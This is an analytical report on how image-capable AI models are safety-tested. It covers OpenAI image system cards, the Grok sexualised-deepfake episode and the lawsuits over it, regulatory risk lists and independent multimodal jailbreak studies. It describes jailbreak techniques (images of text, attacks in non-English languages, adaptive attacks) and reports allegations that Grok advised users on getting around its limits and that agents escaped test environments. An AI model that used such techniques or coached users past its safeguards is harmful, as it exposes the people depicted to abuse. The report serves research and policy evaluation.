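OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) and *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) give almost the same reason for concern. Each model was more realistic than the last, which without safeguards could allow "more convincing deepfakes", including political and sexual images of real people. Images 2.5 was also better at preserving details during edits. For that release, OpenAI described a check that considers the uploaded image and the prompt together to spot malicious edits, which is the right kind of safeguard for the bikini example.

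| | GPT-4o images, March 2025 | Images 2.0, April 2026 | Images 2.5, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy areas with their own safety scores | Erotic content; violence, abuse and hate; illicit instructions | None | Sexual content; hate; violence and gore; extremism; self-harm; political content; abuse; wrongdoing; other |
| Over-refusal score | Yes | No | No |
| Biological risk | No new evaluation | Expert review of images | Capability test |
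| Separate score for edits of real people | No | No | No |

Biology is the clearest addition to OpenAI's image tests. In 2025, OpenAI decided that its image generator did not require new tests for catastrophic risks. A year later, it prompted Images 2.0 for pictures, such as infographics, that could help a novice make dangerous substances. A bioweapons expert judged a few of them accurate enough to potentially help, so OpenAI applied the safeguards it uses for models with High biological capability. For Images 2.5, OpenAI adapted its standard biology and cybersecurity questions by having the model write its reasoning and answer inside a picture. The model did not reach the High threshold in either area, but OpenAI kept the biological safeguards as a precaution.

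Political content received its own score, and bias results were no longer reported. Neither 2026 card describes a general campaign by outside red teamers like the one in 2025.

OpenAI also changed how it measures success. For Images 2.0, it used prompts written to produce forbidden images, and an AI grader judged each result by the consensus of ten attempts. OpenAI then checked how many of the forbidden images its filters would have caught. It did this for both the model's standard mode and a "thinking" mode that reasons before drawing.

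| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Images that broke policy | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Bad images the filters caught | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Bad images the filters missed | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |
| Safe outcomes overall | 99.1% | 99.2% |

In thinking mode, the filters missed three times as large a share of bad images, perhaps because the crude ones were already gone. Users were still about equally safe in both modes because the thinking model often turned a bad request into an acceptable picture. The catch rate alone therefore makes thinking mode look much more dangerous than standard mode, and the last row alone doesn't show how much standard mode relied on its filters.

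For Images 2.5, OpenAI classified the outcome of every prompt as a safe image, an unsafe request that the system blocked, or an unsafe image that would have reached the user. The figures below are for Sunburst, one of the model's two versions. The last column shows Images 2.0 for comparison.

| Category | Safe image | Blocked | Unsafe image shown | Shown by Images 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 2.07% |
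| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% | 1.06% |
| Wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 2.45% |
| Other | 74.5% | 23.9% | 1.64% | 2.08% |
| All prompts | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% | 1.64% |

Protection against sexual images comes almost entirely from blocking. Only about one in ten sexual prompts led to a harmless picture, compared with most political prompts. A company can loosen or remove filters without training a new model, so it could quickly undo most of this protection by changing product settings.

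The evidence of improvement over Images 2.0 is weak. OpenAI found no statistically significant difference in unsafe images shown, either overall or in any category. The percentages for sexual content are consistent with a set of 193 prompts, in which failures would have fallen from four to one. Images 2.0 also looks worse in this comparison than it did in April, when about 0.9% of prompts led to an unsafe image that its filters missed. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference, but it probably changed the prompts or how it counted failures.

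OpenAI's categorization of real people is harder to excuse. It names deepfakes as the main new danger in the card, yet it puts "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" under "Other", along with religious satire and jailbreak attempts. The percentages in that row imply more than 800 prompts, so the safeguards could fail badly on a few dozen involving real people without changing the score much. Sexual and political deepfakes may instead be counted under the sexual and political headings, but OpenAI doesn't separate real people from imaginary ones there either. The table has no row for minors, although OpenAI says it runs several evaluations for higher-risk categories involving them.

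### How people used Grok

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which is now a SpaceX subsidiary called SpaceX Super Intelligence. Its image and video tool is Grok Imagine. Grok is also available on Musk's social network, X. According to a lawsuit by the state of Virginia, image generation and editing on X opened to all users in December 2025 (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, Associated Press). A stranger could take an ordinary photo from someone's post, sexualise it, and circulate the result on the same network (Popular AI, 2026, *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*).

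Many people did so within weeks. The research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between December 25 and January 1. According to Computer Weekly, the group found that 53% contained people in "minimal attire", and that 81% of these images showed people who presented as women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok posted about 3 million sexualised images on X in a short period from late December, including about 23,000 of children. The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot's generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026) reports that almost 30% of the images of children the group found were still on X a week or more after someone flagged them.

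At this scale, even good filters would let many abusive requests through. If a service received 3 million such requests and blocked 99% of them, it would still produce 30,000 abusive images.

Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, contacted X on January 5 and opened a formal investigation on January 12. Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily blocked Grok that weekend, according to a BBC report summarised in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *UK media watchdog opens formal investigation into X*. By January 15, X had told Ofcom that it had introduced measures to stop the Grok account from creating intimate images of people (Ofcom, 2026). Ofcom welcomed this but continued its investigation and posted another update on it in October.

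In the United States, 35 attorneys general wrote to xAI asking it to remove the existing images, act against the users who had made illegal ones, and let everyone on X decide whether Grok could edit their content, according to the DC Office of the Attorney General's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit*. Baltimore sued in March, alleging in its *Complaint* (2026) that the companies had broken the city's consumer protection law. Virginia and Oregon filed similar suits on November 23, and the courts have not yet ruled on their claims.

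In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that the platform still hosted explicit AI-generated content despite the January measures. Virginia and Oregon also allege that Grok can still generate new images of this kind and that it advises users on how to get around its limits.

### What xAI had published about testing

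xAI had a patchy record on safety reports before the episode. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*. The card that followed in August, xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), covers refusals of harmful requests, the misuse of Grok as an agent, and attempts by outsiders to hijack it.

xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card*, dated November 17, 2025, was the last card before the flood of images. xAI reused a set of single requests that violated its safety policy and had another model grade whether Grok helped or refused. The card also described input filters for several kinds of request, including ones involving child sexual abuse material, so xAI had recognised the most serious category. But testing whether a chat model helps with forbidden requests can't show what an image tool does with an innocent photo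 and a short instruction to change someone's clothes.

xAI doesn't appear to have published a card for Grok Imagine, or any account of testing sexualised edits of real people's photos before December 2025. Later cards don't fill the gap. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), published in April after months of public anger about images, describes tests in various domains "with a focus on catastrophic risk". It reports that Grok broke policy on almost none of the harmful chat requests. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* describes a model that accepts images but is primarily a text model.

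In December, everyone on X became able to edit photos right beside other people's pictures, with an audience for the results. Reports tied to new chat models could easily miss this change. Grok Imagine had offered a "spicy" setting since August 2025, so the ability to make sexual pictures was not new. Developers who assessed marginal risk from the model's abilities alone might have found little to test, but if they had also considered distribution, they would have put edits of strangers' photos near the top of the list.

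### Untested, badly protected or allowed

The company blamed its users in a statement quoted by Silverman (2026) in *Elon Musk's SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*. It said that people who tried to make such material broke its terms and were "working aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". It also said it had promptly tightened its protections and was still testing and adjusting them. On this account, xAI prohibited the behaviour and had safeguards against it, but they were too weak.

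There is strong evidence that the safeguards were weak, but not that defeating them took much effort. Users made millions of images in a short time, which suggests that ordinary requests often worked, and The Record reports that users found they could easily turn a single photograph into a realistic nude. X announced new restrictions within ten days of Ofcom's first contact, so at least some of the missing protection was evidently not difficult to build.

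Whether xAI's policy allowed the edits depends on whether they showed children or adults. The company prohibits sexual images of children, and its filters covered such material before the episode, so there is little reason to think its written rules permitted those edits. For adults, Musk wrote on January 14 that Grok's adult setting was supposed to allow upper-body nudity only of "imaginary adult humans (not real ones)". The rule is clear, but he stated it after the scandal had begun. The previous August, PetaPixel's *xAI's Grok AI Lets Users Create 'Spicy' NSFW Images and Videos* (2025) had found that Grok Imagine generally let users depict real people, with some extra restrictions.

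An image can also be sexualised without being explicit. xAI's November statement rules out explicit images of real people made without their consent, but a picture that puts a stranger in a bikini may not count as explicit, and AI Forensics found many images of people in minimal attire. xAI's rules may therefore have permitted much of what people objected to, though confirming this would require the internal guidance in force that December. Riana Pfefferkorn, a technology policy researcher at Stanford, told Business Insider that a company that doesn't draw a hard line against unpleasant content faces "a more complex problem with more gray areas" (*Behind Grok's sexy settings, workers review explicit and disturbing content*).

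The state lawsuits go much further. Virginia alleges that the companies removed standard safeguards to attract users, and that the weakness was "not a failure but a feature". The 35 attorneys general had made a similar argument about the spicy setting, according to Kelley Drye's *35 State AGs Don't Grok xAI, Issue Letter of Concern*. The marketing of that setting shows that xAI wanted Grok to produce sexual content, but the states will need internal evidence to prove that xAI wanted sexual images of children or of people who hadn't consented.

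The possibility that nobody tested photo edits is the hardest to assess, because xAI may have run tests without publishing them, but there are some signs of neglect. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, examined three annual risk reports X produced under European law and found that none assessed Grok. One classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". These reports cover the social network and are not red-teaming results, but they were an obvious place to consider the network's built-in image editor. Vergnolle also cites a Washington Post report that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. A team that small could have tried a few dozen edits in an afternoon but could hardly have run a broad red-teaming campaign.

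The public evidence shows that the safeguards were too weak, and the rules probably allowed some of the milder edits of adults. Nothing public shows that xAI tested these edits before it opened the tool to everyone. SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (2026) reports that the investigation covers whether X updated its risk assessment before making significant changes, so Ofcom may be able to find out whether xAI tested them.

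## Official risk lists and what they require for images

Ofcom is examining whether X assessed the risks before it changed its service. Governments can also name the risks that developers should test. Several official lists do this, but none requires developers to test medical advice, stereotyping, geolocation or person identification with images.

### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to the White House, according to *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023), a notice from the US privacy group EPIC. The official text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), commits the companies to internal and external red teaming with "significant attention" to five areas. OpenAI published the GPT-4V card two months later.

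| Area in the commitments | Treatment in the GPT-4V card |
|---|---|
| Biological, chemical and radiological risks | Set aside, though the science tests touched on drugs and poisons |
| Cyber capabilities | Not among the six areas |
| System interaction and tool use | Set aside |
| Self-replication | Set aside |
| Societal risks, such as bias and discrimination | Stereotyping and ungrounded inferences |

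Bias is the only clear overlap between the lists, although hateful content and disinformation might also count as societal risks. The commitments mention medicine only as a benefit, in a promise to support work on problems such as early cancer detection. They include privacy as a topic for research but not for red teaming. They mention images mainly in a promise to mark AI-generated pictures, which has little to do with models that take images as input.

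The commitments covered only new models more powerful overall than those already released, such as GPT-4, so they probably didn't apply to GPT-4V. OpenAI had already assessed GPT-4 for weapons, system interaction and self-replication risks in March 2023, so the commitments can't be why it first looked at them. The companies' existing tests may have influenced the list. The evidence that the commitments influenced Google is better, because Google stated that the areas for Gemini's outside testers included those in the commitments.

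The Associated Press report *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), published by PBS, pointed out that the commitments didn't specify who would audit the companies or hold them accountable.

### How the EU Code identifies risks

The EU's AI Act legally requires companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which are roughly risks of large-scale harm from the models' advanced abilities. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on July 10, 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as signatories, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show compliance another way.

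The text of the safety chapter, republished in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, sets out a process that a signatory must complete before releasing a model:

1. It lists risks the model might create to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must draw on a set of examples that includes discrimination, privacy, hateful or false content, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. It also considers past incidents and information from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.
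2. It decides which of these risks are systemic. A systemic risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale.
3. It adds four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers.
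4. It writes scenarios for each risk, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be.
5. It decides whether the risks are acceptable. If they aren't, it must reduce them and repeat the assessment before release.

The second step leaves so much to the developer's judgement that two careful developers could reach opposite conclusions about geolocation. A stalker who locates someone's home from a photo threatens that person's privacy, so a signatory would have good reason to put geolocation on its first list. The risk can also spread easily, because anyone with the app can try it. But the risk must be specific to the most advanced models, and o3 did only slightly better on average than Google Lens.

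Medical advice is probably less likely to qualify under the Code's definition, which gives more weight to harms that grow with a model's abilities. A misread dose endangers someone's health, but weaker models misread labels too, and probably more often. Many of GPT-4V's faults came from reading images poorly and answering confidently. A developer could still argue that better models create more medical risk because people trust them more.

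### Whether image input counts

The Code lists the ability to process images, audio and video as a possible source of systemic risk. Signatories must test their models "in the modalities relevant to the systemic risk". If showing a model photos of a failed experiment could help someone make a weapon, the developer should test the model with such photos. The developer is the first to judge whether images are relevant.

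Tests must also match how people are expected to use the model and its tools. If a developer had classified geolocation as a systemic risk, it could not have relied on a test of o3 without cropping or web search.

Signatories to the Code can do less testing if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one they have already assessed. To qualify, they must foresee no materially different way for the harm to occur, and the new model must score at most slightly higher on relevant benchmarks. OpenAI used looser reasoning in 2023 when it wrote that GPT-4V inherited GPT-4's weapons assessment. Under the Code, it would have had to consider whether the model's ability to read diagrams created a new way to cause harm.

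Signatories must describe to the AI Office how they identified their risks, and keep a record of key decisions in case it asks. They have to publish only a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The AI Office could therefore learn why a company left out geolocation even if the company's system card never mentions it.

### The Commission's powers and guidance

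The Commission has been able to enforce these obligations since August 2, 2026. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office prefers to start with technical discussions. If those are not enough, it can demand information, evaluate a model, order the provider to reduce a risk, or have the model withdrawn. It can also fine the provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026).

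*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets the procedural rules, under which the European Commission may ask for as much access as the developer's own employees have, including to the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). It can also appoint independent experts. The access rules don't limit evaluations to text, so the Commission could run its own image tests.

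Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk. The Office's best-known inquiries concern agents. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was still studying OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies about agents that had escaped from test environments and hacked other organisations.

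Recent guidance covers other parts of the Code. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in October, interprets the rules on who within a company manages risk. The AI Office has also sought experts' advice on evaluation methods through the Commission's *Call for participants*.

It is hard to tell whether the Code has changed what developers test with images. Daws (2026), in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, reports that OpenAI described how its safety work fits the Code, but OpenAI never explained why it chose its current image tests. Google's four severe-risk domains resemble the Code's four risks more closely, and Google added harmful manipulation after its 2024 framework. However, Google said it based its choice on its own early research. The Code's drafters also considered existing international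 approaches, so the influence could have run in either direction.

Since December 2, 2026, the amended AI Act has banned AI systems that generate non-consensual sexually explicit content or child sexual abuse material, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Code is much less strict and only includes such images among the examples that signatories must draw on. The ban does not itself require testing, but a developer can hardly know whether its photo editor complies without trying to make it produce the banned material.

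### The wider American list

The US standards agency, NIST, published a broader list in July 2024. Its Generative AI Profile, also called NIST AI 600-1, names 12 risks:

- information or capabilities for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- confabulation, which means false output stated with confidence
- dangerous, violent or hateful content
- data privacy
- environmental impacts
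- harmful bias and homogenization
- human-AI configuration, which includes relying on a system too much
- information integrity, which includes disinformation
- information security
- intellectual property
- obscene, degrading or abusive content
- problems with components that come from other suppliers

The profile suggests about 200 actions for managing these risks, including red teaming, but all are voluntary. It is meant for any organisation that builds or uses generative AI, so the risks it covers aren't limited to those specific to the most advanced models.

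This makes the profile a better fit for everyday uses of images. One of its examples of confabulation is a false summary of a patient's records that leads a doctor to choose the wrong treatment. A misread scan could do the same. Its definition of the privacy risk covers biometric, health and location data, and it warns that models may infer sensitive facts by combining information from different sources. This fairly describes how o3 can work out where a photo was taken, although the profile doesn't discuss photo geolocation. For bias, it cites image generators that show too few women and people from racial minorities when asked for pictures of doctors or judges.

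A developer that tested images under every heading in the profile would probably cover most of the subjects OpenAI red-teamed in 2023, but no law requires developers to follow the profile.

### Why faces carry legal risk

Biometric privacy law gives developers a separate reason to test person identification. A 2008 Illinois law requires private companies to inform people and get their written consent before collecting a scan of their face geometry. Each affected person can sue for $1,000 if the violation was negligent and $5,000 if it was intentional or reckless. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a case about software that suggested names for the people in users' photos.

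Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act doesn't count an ordinary photograph as a biometric identifier. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation similarly treats a photo as biometric data only when someone processes it with technical means that can uniquely identify a person. The regulation generally prohibits processing a photo for that purpose unless the person explicitly consents or another exception applies. It is less clear how these laws apply to a model that turns a whole picture into tokens without measuring the face separately, but a model that names a stranger from their face creates a more obvious legal problem than one that describes their clothes.

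OpenAI cited privacy law as one reason it was cautious about faces in GPT-4V. A company that relies on refusals to reduce its legal risk needs to know how often the model fails to refuse.

These laws are a poor guide to the rest of the category. They don't cover a model that identifies someone from a name badge. They also give a company little reason to worry about over-refusal, because refusing to discuss faces at all is legally safer than giving a blind user a useful description.

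The AI Act also bans some systems that use biometric data to infer traits such as religion or sexual orientation. A chatbot that guessed a stranger's religion from their face might come close to breaking that rule, but one that called the stranger untrustworthy probably wouldn't.

### Four image categories compared

| Category | White House commitments | EU Code | NIST profile | Biometric privacy law |
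|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | Absent | Not named; could enter as a public health risk | Suggested, under confabulation | Absent |
| Stereotyping | Promised, as bias, for models in scope | Discrimination is an example to draw on | Suggested, under harmful bias | Mostly absent |
| Geolocation | Absent | Not named; could enter through privacy | Suggested, under data privacy | Absent |
| Person identification | Absent | Not named; could enter through privacy | Suggested, under data privacy | No required test, but a strong reason to run one |

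The label "suggested" overstates how clearly the lists cover geolocation and person identification. They name a general privacy risk, and a developer has to infer that it includes both.

### For and against a legal minimum

The White House wrote in 2023 that managing AI's risks would require "new laws, rules, oversight, and enforcement". The case for a legal minimum is strongest when the person at risk isn't the customer, because someone whose balcony appears in a stalker's photo can't punish the developer by switching to another chatbot. A minimum list would also stop developers from dropping categories without explanation, as OpenAI dropped illicit conduct and attack planning from its published image tests. Voluntary schemes depend on participation, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, expects the Code to improve safety meaningfully "provided the Code is widely adopted".

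The main argument against a fixed list is that it takes testers' time away from unlisted risks. A committee would be unlikely to anticipate some of these, such as GPT-4o's unprompted imitation of a user's voice. Under the Code, 20 business days is a suitable minimum for most evaluations of a systemic risk, and a company may have several to run for each release. Lists also change slowly. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute reprinted with the safety chapter, the experts who led the drafting wrote that it had taken nine months, and suggested a review perhaps every two years. OpenAI now updates its models far more often.

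A list can also shrink for political reasons. In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called on NIST to remove references to misinformation and to diversity, equity and inclusion from its main AI risk framework, which the generative AI profile accompanies.

The Code's drafters tried to leave room for new risks. Signatories must include open-ended testing in their evaluations, but its purpose is to understand risks they have already identified, so it may not reveal a new category. The drafters also wanted the AI Office to set up a foresight unit, because it was "nobody's job" there to follow developments at the frontier. But they wanted the legal duties to apply only to risks specific to the most advanced models, which would probably exclude many everyday mistakes with images. METR (2025), a research group that evaluates AI models, used the chapter as the main basis for a sample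 safety framework on "potential catastrophic risks".

The time a minimum list would take from other red-teaming depends on which tests it requires. An expert campaign on biological weapons takes weeks, but a developer can rerun a few hundred image prompts automatically at little cost. A law could therefore require such automated tests for medical images, stereotyping, geolocation and person identification, with a published score for each, and leave specialists most of their time for exploration. Replacing those tests once every model scores 99% would be harder, since regulators usually change rules more slowly than companies change models.

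## What independent tests and critics find missing

Independent researchers can choose their own risk categories and test several companies' models with the same prompts, a comparison that system cards rarely include. Their results help check whether adding an image always makes a request riskier and whether a model that scores well in one category will do well in others, two assumptions a developer might make when planning its tests.

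### The same request with and without a picture

*Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2025) compared prompts containing images with text-only prompts. The researchers, who work for the data company Appen, asked 26 experienced red teamers to write 726 prompts about illegal activity, disinformation and unethical behaviour. Half the prompts combined text with an image, and the other half made the same requests using the same strategies in text alone. Seventeen people then rated four models' answers on a five-point scale from "not at all harmful" to "extremely harmful", without knowing which model had written them.

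Mistral's Pixtral 12B did worst, with 62% of ratings above "not at all harmful". The rate was 39% for Alibaba's Qwen VL Plus, 19% for GPT-4o and 11% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5. These rates include answers that raters considered only mildly harmful. If only "very" and "extremely harmful" ratings count, the rates fall to about 38%, 20%, 9% and 3% respectively.

Text-only prompts worked slightly more often overall than prompts with images (35% against 31%), but GPT-4o accounts for that difference. Its rate was 30% for text and 8% with images. The other three models together had rates of about 37% for text and 38% with images.

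The design of the pairs may explain why images added so little. In 211 of the 363 image prompts, the picture was harmless and the harmful part was in the words, so ordinary text safeguards could catch it. Some pairs also weren't quite equivalent. In one pair, which asked for a pop singer's home address, the text version named the singer and the image version used a photo instead. A model that refuses to name people in photos would probably refuse the image version, so the photo made that request safer.

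In a 2026 follow-up, the same team put the unchanged prompts to a newer model from each company.

| Older and newer model | Older, with image | Older, text only | Newer, with image | Newer, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-5 | 8% | 30% | 27% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% | 14% | 19% | 20% |
| Pixtral 12B, Pixtral Large | 61% | 64% | 50% | 60% |
| Qwen VL Plus, Qwen Omni | 45% | 32% | 35% | 33% |

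The follow-up's figures for the older models differ from the earlier ones by up to two percentage points. GPT-5's rate on image prompts was more than three times GPT-4o's, while its rate on text prompts was a little lower. Using only the text prompts from this test would have shown OpenAI a small improvement but not the large decline on image prompts.

A different group of 12 people rated the newer models' answers, so part of the change may come from the raters. But stricter raters would have raised the rates for all four companies, and Mistral's and Alibaba's fell. The prompts, if anything, favoured the newer models, because the testers could rewrite a prompt after an older model had refused it. A more likely explanation is that the newer GPT and Claude models refused outright less often, and a full answer is more likely than a refusal to contain something harmful.

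All eight models are outdated, and the prompts were single requests in US English. The scores therefore matter less now than the evidence that image and text safety can move in opposite directions between versions.

### Other languages and other kinds of image

Derner and Batistič (2025), in *Beyond Words*, gave three models harmful requests in seven languages, both as typed text and as a plain picture of the same text. GPT-4.1 mini gave harmful answers to 1% of the typed requests in English and 5% of the pictured ones. In Slovenian, the rates were 2% and 21%. Meta's Llama 4 Scout, however, gave harmful answers to fewer English requests when they were pictured (4%) than when they were typed (11%).

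OpenAI had tested much the same trick on GPT-4V in 2023, and the launch system refused every request in one set of screenshots. Repeating that test on GPT-4.1 mini only in English would have missed most of the problem.

*Lingua-SafetyBench* (Shi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger set of 100,440 harmful image-text pairs, about 10,000 in each of ten languages. The harm is mainly in the text in roughly half the pairs, where the picture is harmless, and mainly in the picture in the rest. The researchers tested 11 fairly small, openly available models and used GPT-5 to grade the answers.

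Attacks succeeded 47% of the time on average when the harm was in the text and 32% when it was in the image. The rate also varied with the kind of image, from 21% for pictures without writing to 35% for pictures of written keywords and 40% for images that combined the two. Every item includes an image, so these results can't show whether removing the image would make a request safer. They suggest that these models extract a harmful request more readily from writing than from a scene.

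Some models may resist harmful image prompts only because they misunderstand the picture. Shi and colleagues found some signs of this when they compared attacks in ten languages. When the harm was in the text, attacks worked less often in English and Chinese than in the other eight languages (44% against 48%), presumably because companies do more safety training in those two. When the harm was in the image, attacks worked slightly more often in English and Chinese (34% against 32%). In one example, a model understood the English version of a malicious image and complied, but misread the Arabic version and answered a different, harmless question.

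The first assumption therefore doesn't always hold. An image can make the same request more or less likely to succeed, depending on the model, the language and how much of the request the model has to get from the picture. Developers have reason to test images separately because they can't predict the results from a model's text scores.

### Judging the picture and the words together

The tests so far mostly use requests in which either the text or the image is harmful by itself. VLSU, by Palaskar and colleagues at Apple, also covers harm that appears only when the two are combined. It contains 8,187 pairs of real images and text in 15 harm categories. People rated each image, each text and each combination as safe, borderline or unsafe. "Borderline" means the material touches on a harmful subject without a malicious purpose, such as a question about when the events in a disturbing historical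 photo took place. A model should answer such questions, with some care.

Rating the image, the text and the combination of the two on a three-level scale gives 27 possible patterns, but only 17 occur in practice, partly because a harmless picture can't make a clearly unsafe text safe. The most difficult pattern is a safe image and a safe text that are unsafe together, such as an ordinary photo of a rooftop with the remark "I've always wondered what falling feels like".

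Accuracy fell as low as 20% on that pattern. In 34% of the errors that Palaskar and colleagues analysed, the model had rated the image and the text correctly on their own but got the combination wrong, so misreading the image was only part of the cause. The models also relied more on the text, as their ratings of the combination matched their ratings of the text more closely than those of the image.

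The researchers told the models to assess the image, then the text, then the two together. This raised GPT-4o's score from 45.8 to 54.4 on a 100-point measure that penalises both missed harms and false alarms, but it hardly changed the results of the better models. People scored 91. A developer probably can't fix the problem just by adding an instruction.

VLSU also shows how much a ranking can depend on whether a test includes harmless examples. On MM-SafetyBench, an older test set, GPT-4o correctly labelled 93.9% of pairs and OpenAI's o1 only 49.1%. On VLSU, the order reversed, with 48.8% for GPT-4o and 83.0% for o1. A model that called everything unsafe would score 100% on MM-SafetyBench, where every pair counts as unsafe, but 33% on VLSU, where about a third do. OpenAI's repeated image tests resemble MM-SafetyBench in lacking harmless examples.

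VLSU is a limited test of how assistants behave because it mostly measures how well models classify image-text pairs, and a model that mislabels a pair might still give a harmless answer. Palaskar and colleagues measured refusals for only two models and used only English text.

### Whether one score predicts another

*A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro…* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on the second assumption because it reports results for the same five chat models on many existing test sets. The table gives the share of safe answers on five of those test sets, the first of which uses only text.

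| Model | Social bias (text) | Harmful memes | Safe parts, unsafe together | Image jailbreaks, MM-SafetyBench | Image jailbreaks, VLJailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 98.0% | 88.7% | 97.0% | 94.8% | 98.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.0% | 72.9% | 95.1% | 90.4% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3-VL | 45.0% | 80.7% | 98.2% | 89.9% | 60.6% |
| Doubao 1.8 | 71.0% | 60.5% | 94.6% | 78.8% | 41.7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 70.0% | 55.4% | 87.4% | 85.3% | 45.7% |

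Models rank in roughly the same order from one image test to another. GPT-5.2 came first or second on every test, and Doubao and Grok were usually at the bottom. But a model's score on one test is a poor guide to how often it will fail on another. Gemini 3 Pro gave safe answers to 90% of the jailbreaks in one set and 62% in another, and a system card could report both results under the same heading.

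Qwen3-VL's image results also did not predict its poor score on social bias. That score probably exaggerates the problem, because the researchers first removed questions that were easy for another Qwen model. Even so, a developer would take a considerable risk by dropping its bias tests because its image scores were good.

In Shi and colleagues' tests, attacks involving physical harm, malware and illegal activity succeeded most often in almost every language, while those involving hate speech and sexual content succeeded less often. Hate and erotic content are two of the four categories left in OpenAI's published image tests. If OpenAI's much larger models follow the same pattern, safeguards already work relatively well on half of those categories.

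Ma and colleagues' third column seems to conflict with VLSU, since all five models gave safe answers at least 87% of the time when only the combination of image and text was unsafe. The models were mostly newer, and this test scored their answers instead of asking them for a label. The test also had only 167 prompts. The automatic grader may have missed some dangerous answers too, because "yes, you can cross now" looks harmless to a grader that ignores the red light in the photo.

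GPT-5.2 gave safe answers to 97% of the image jailbreaks on average, but to only 54% of those in text. The text attacks were much stronger, so this gap doesn't show that images made the model safer. The text attacks used 30 methods, some of which adapted to the model's replies over several turns. For 94 of the 100 harmful requests, at least one method succeeded. The image attacks were fixed prompts from existing sets, because adaptive ones took too long to generate and were unreliable. Ma and colleagues think it reasonable to expect GPT-5.2 to resist adaptive image attacks as well, but its text results are a good reason to doubt that.

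### Gaps in the outsiders' lists

Researchers outside the companies often choose categories much like the companies' own. Papers by Ford, Palaskar and Shi and their colleagues name subjects such as fraud, hate, violence and drugs, but not medical advice or working out where a photo was taken, though Shi and colleagues include a privacy category. Ma and colleagues turned rules from the EU's AI Act and the American NIST framework into tests, including some on biometric surveillance, but ran them only in text. In one test, GPT-5.2 gave a detailed plan for a system that would link people's faces to their political views.

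Some independent tests are deliberately based on developers' own policies. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 "harmful" prompts that another team had written to match 16 categories in large companies' usage policies. A test built this way will miss whatever the policies omit. It can also include prompts that don't clearly break the policies. One prompt asked for tips on using adult dating apps, and of the ten about political activities, only one clearly broke OpenAI's policy. Yet the other team had reported its highest success rate against OpenAI's models in the political category, at over 80%.

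Automatic grading adds another source of error. Suppose two models each give a harmful answer to half of all attacks, and a grader correctly judges 80% of each model's answers. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the measured rates of harmful answers could still be 60% for one model and 46% for the other if the grader tends to mark harmless answers from the first as harmful and miss harmful answers from the second. Graders seem to be improving. GPT-5 agreed with people on 93% of the answers that Shi and colleagues checked, whereas Röttger's team found no accurate automatic grader for its image prompts a year earlier. But a grader with high average agreement can still make different errors on different models.

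### Unclear scope and patchy reporting

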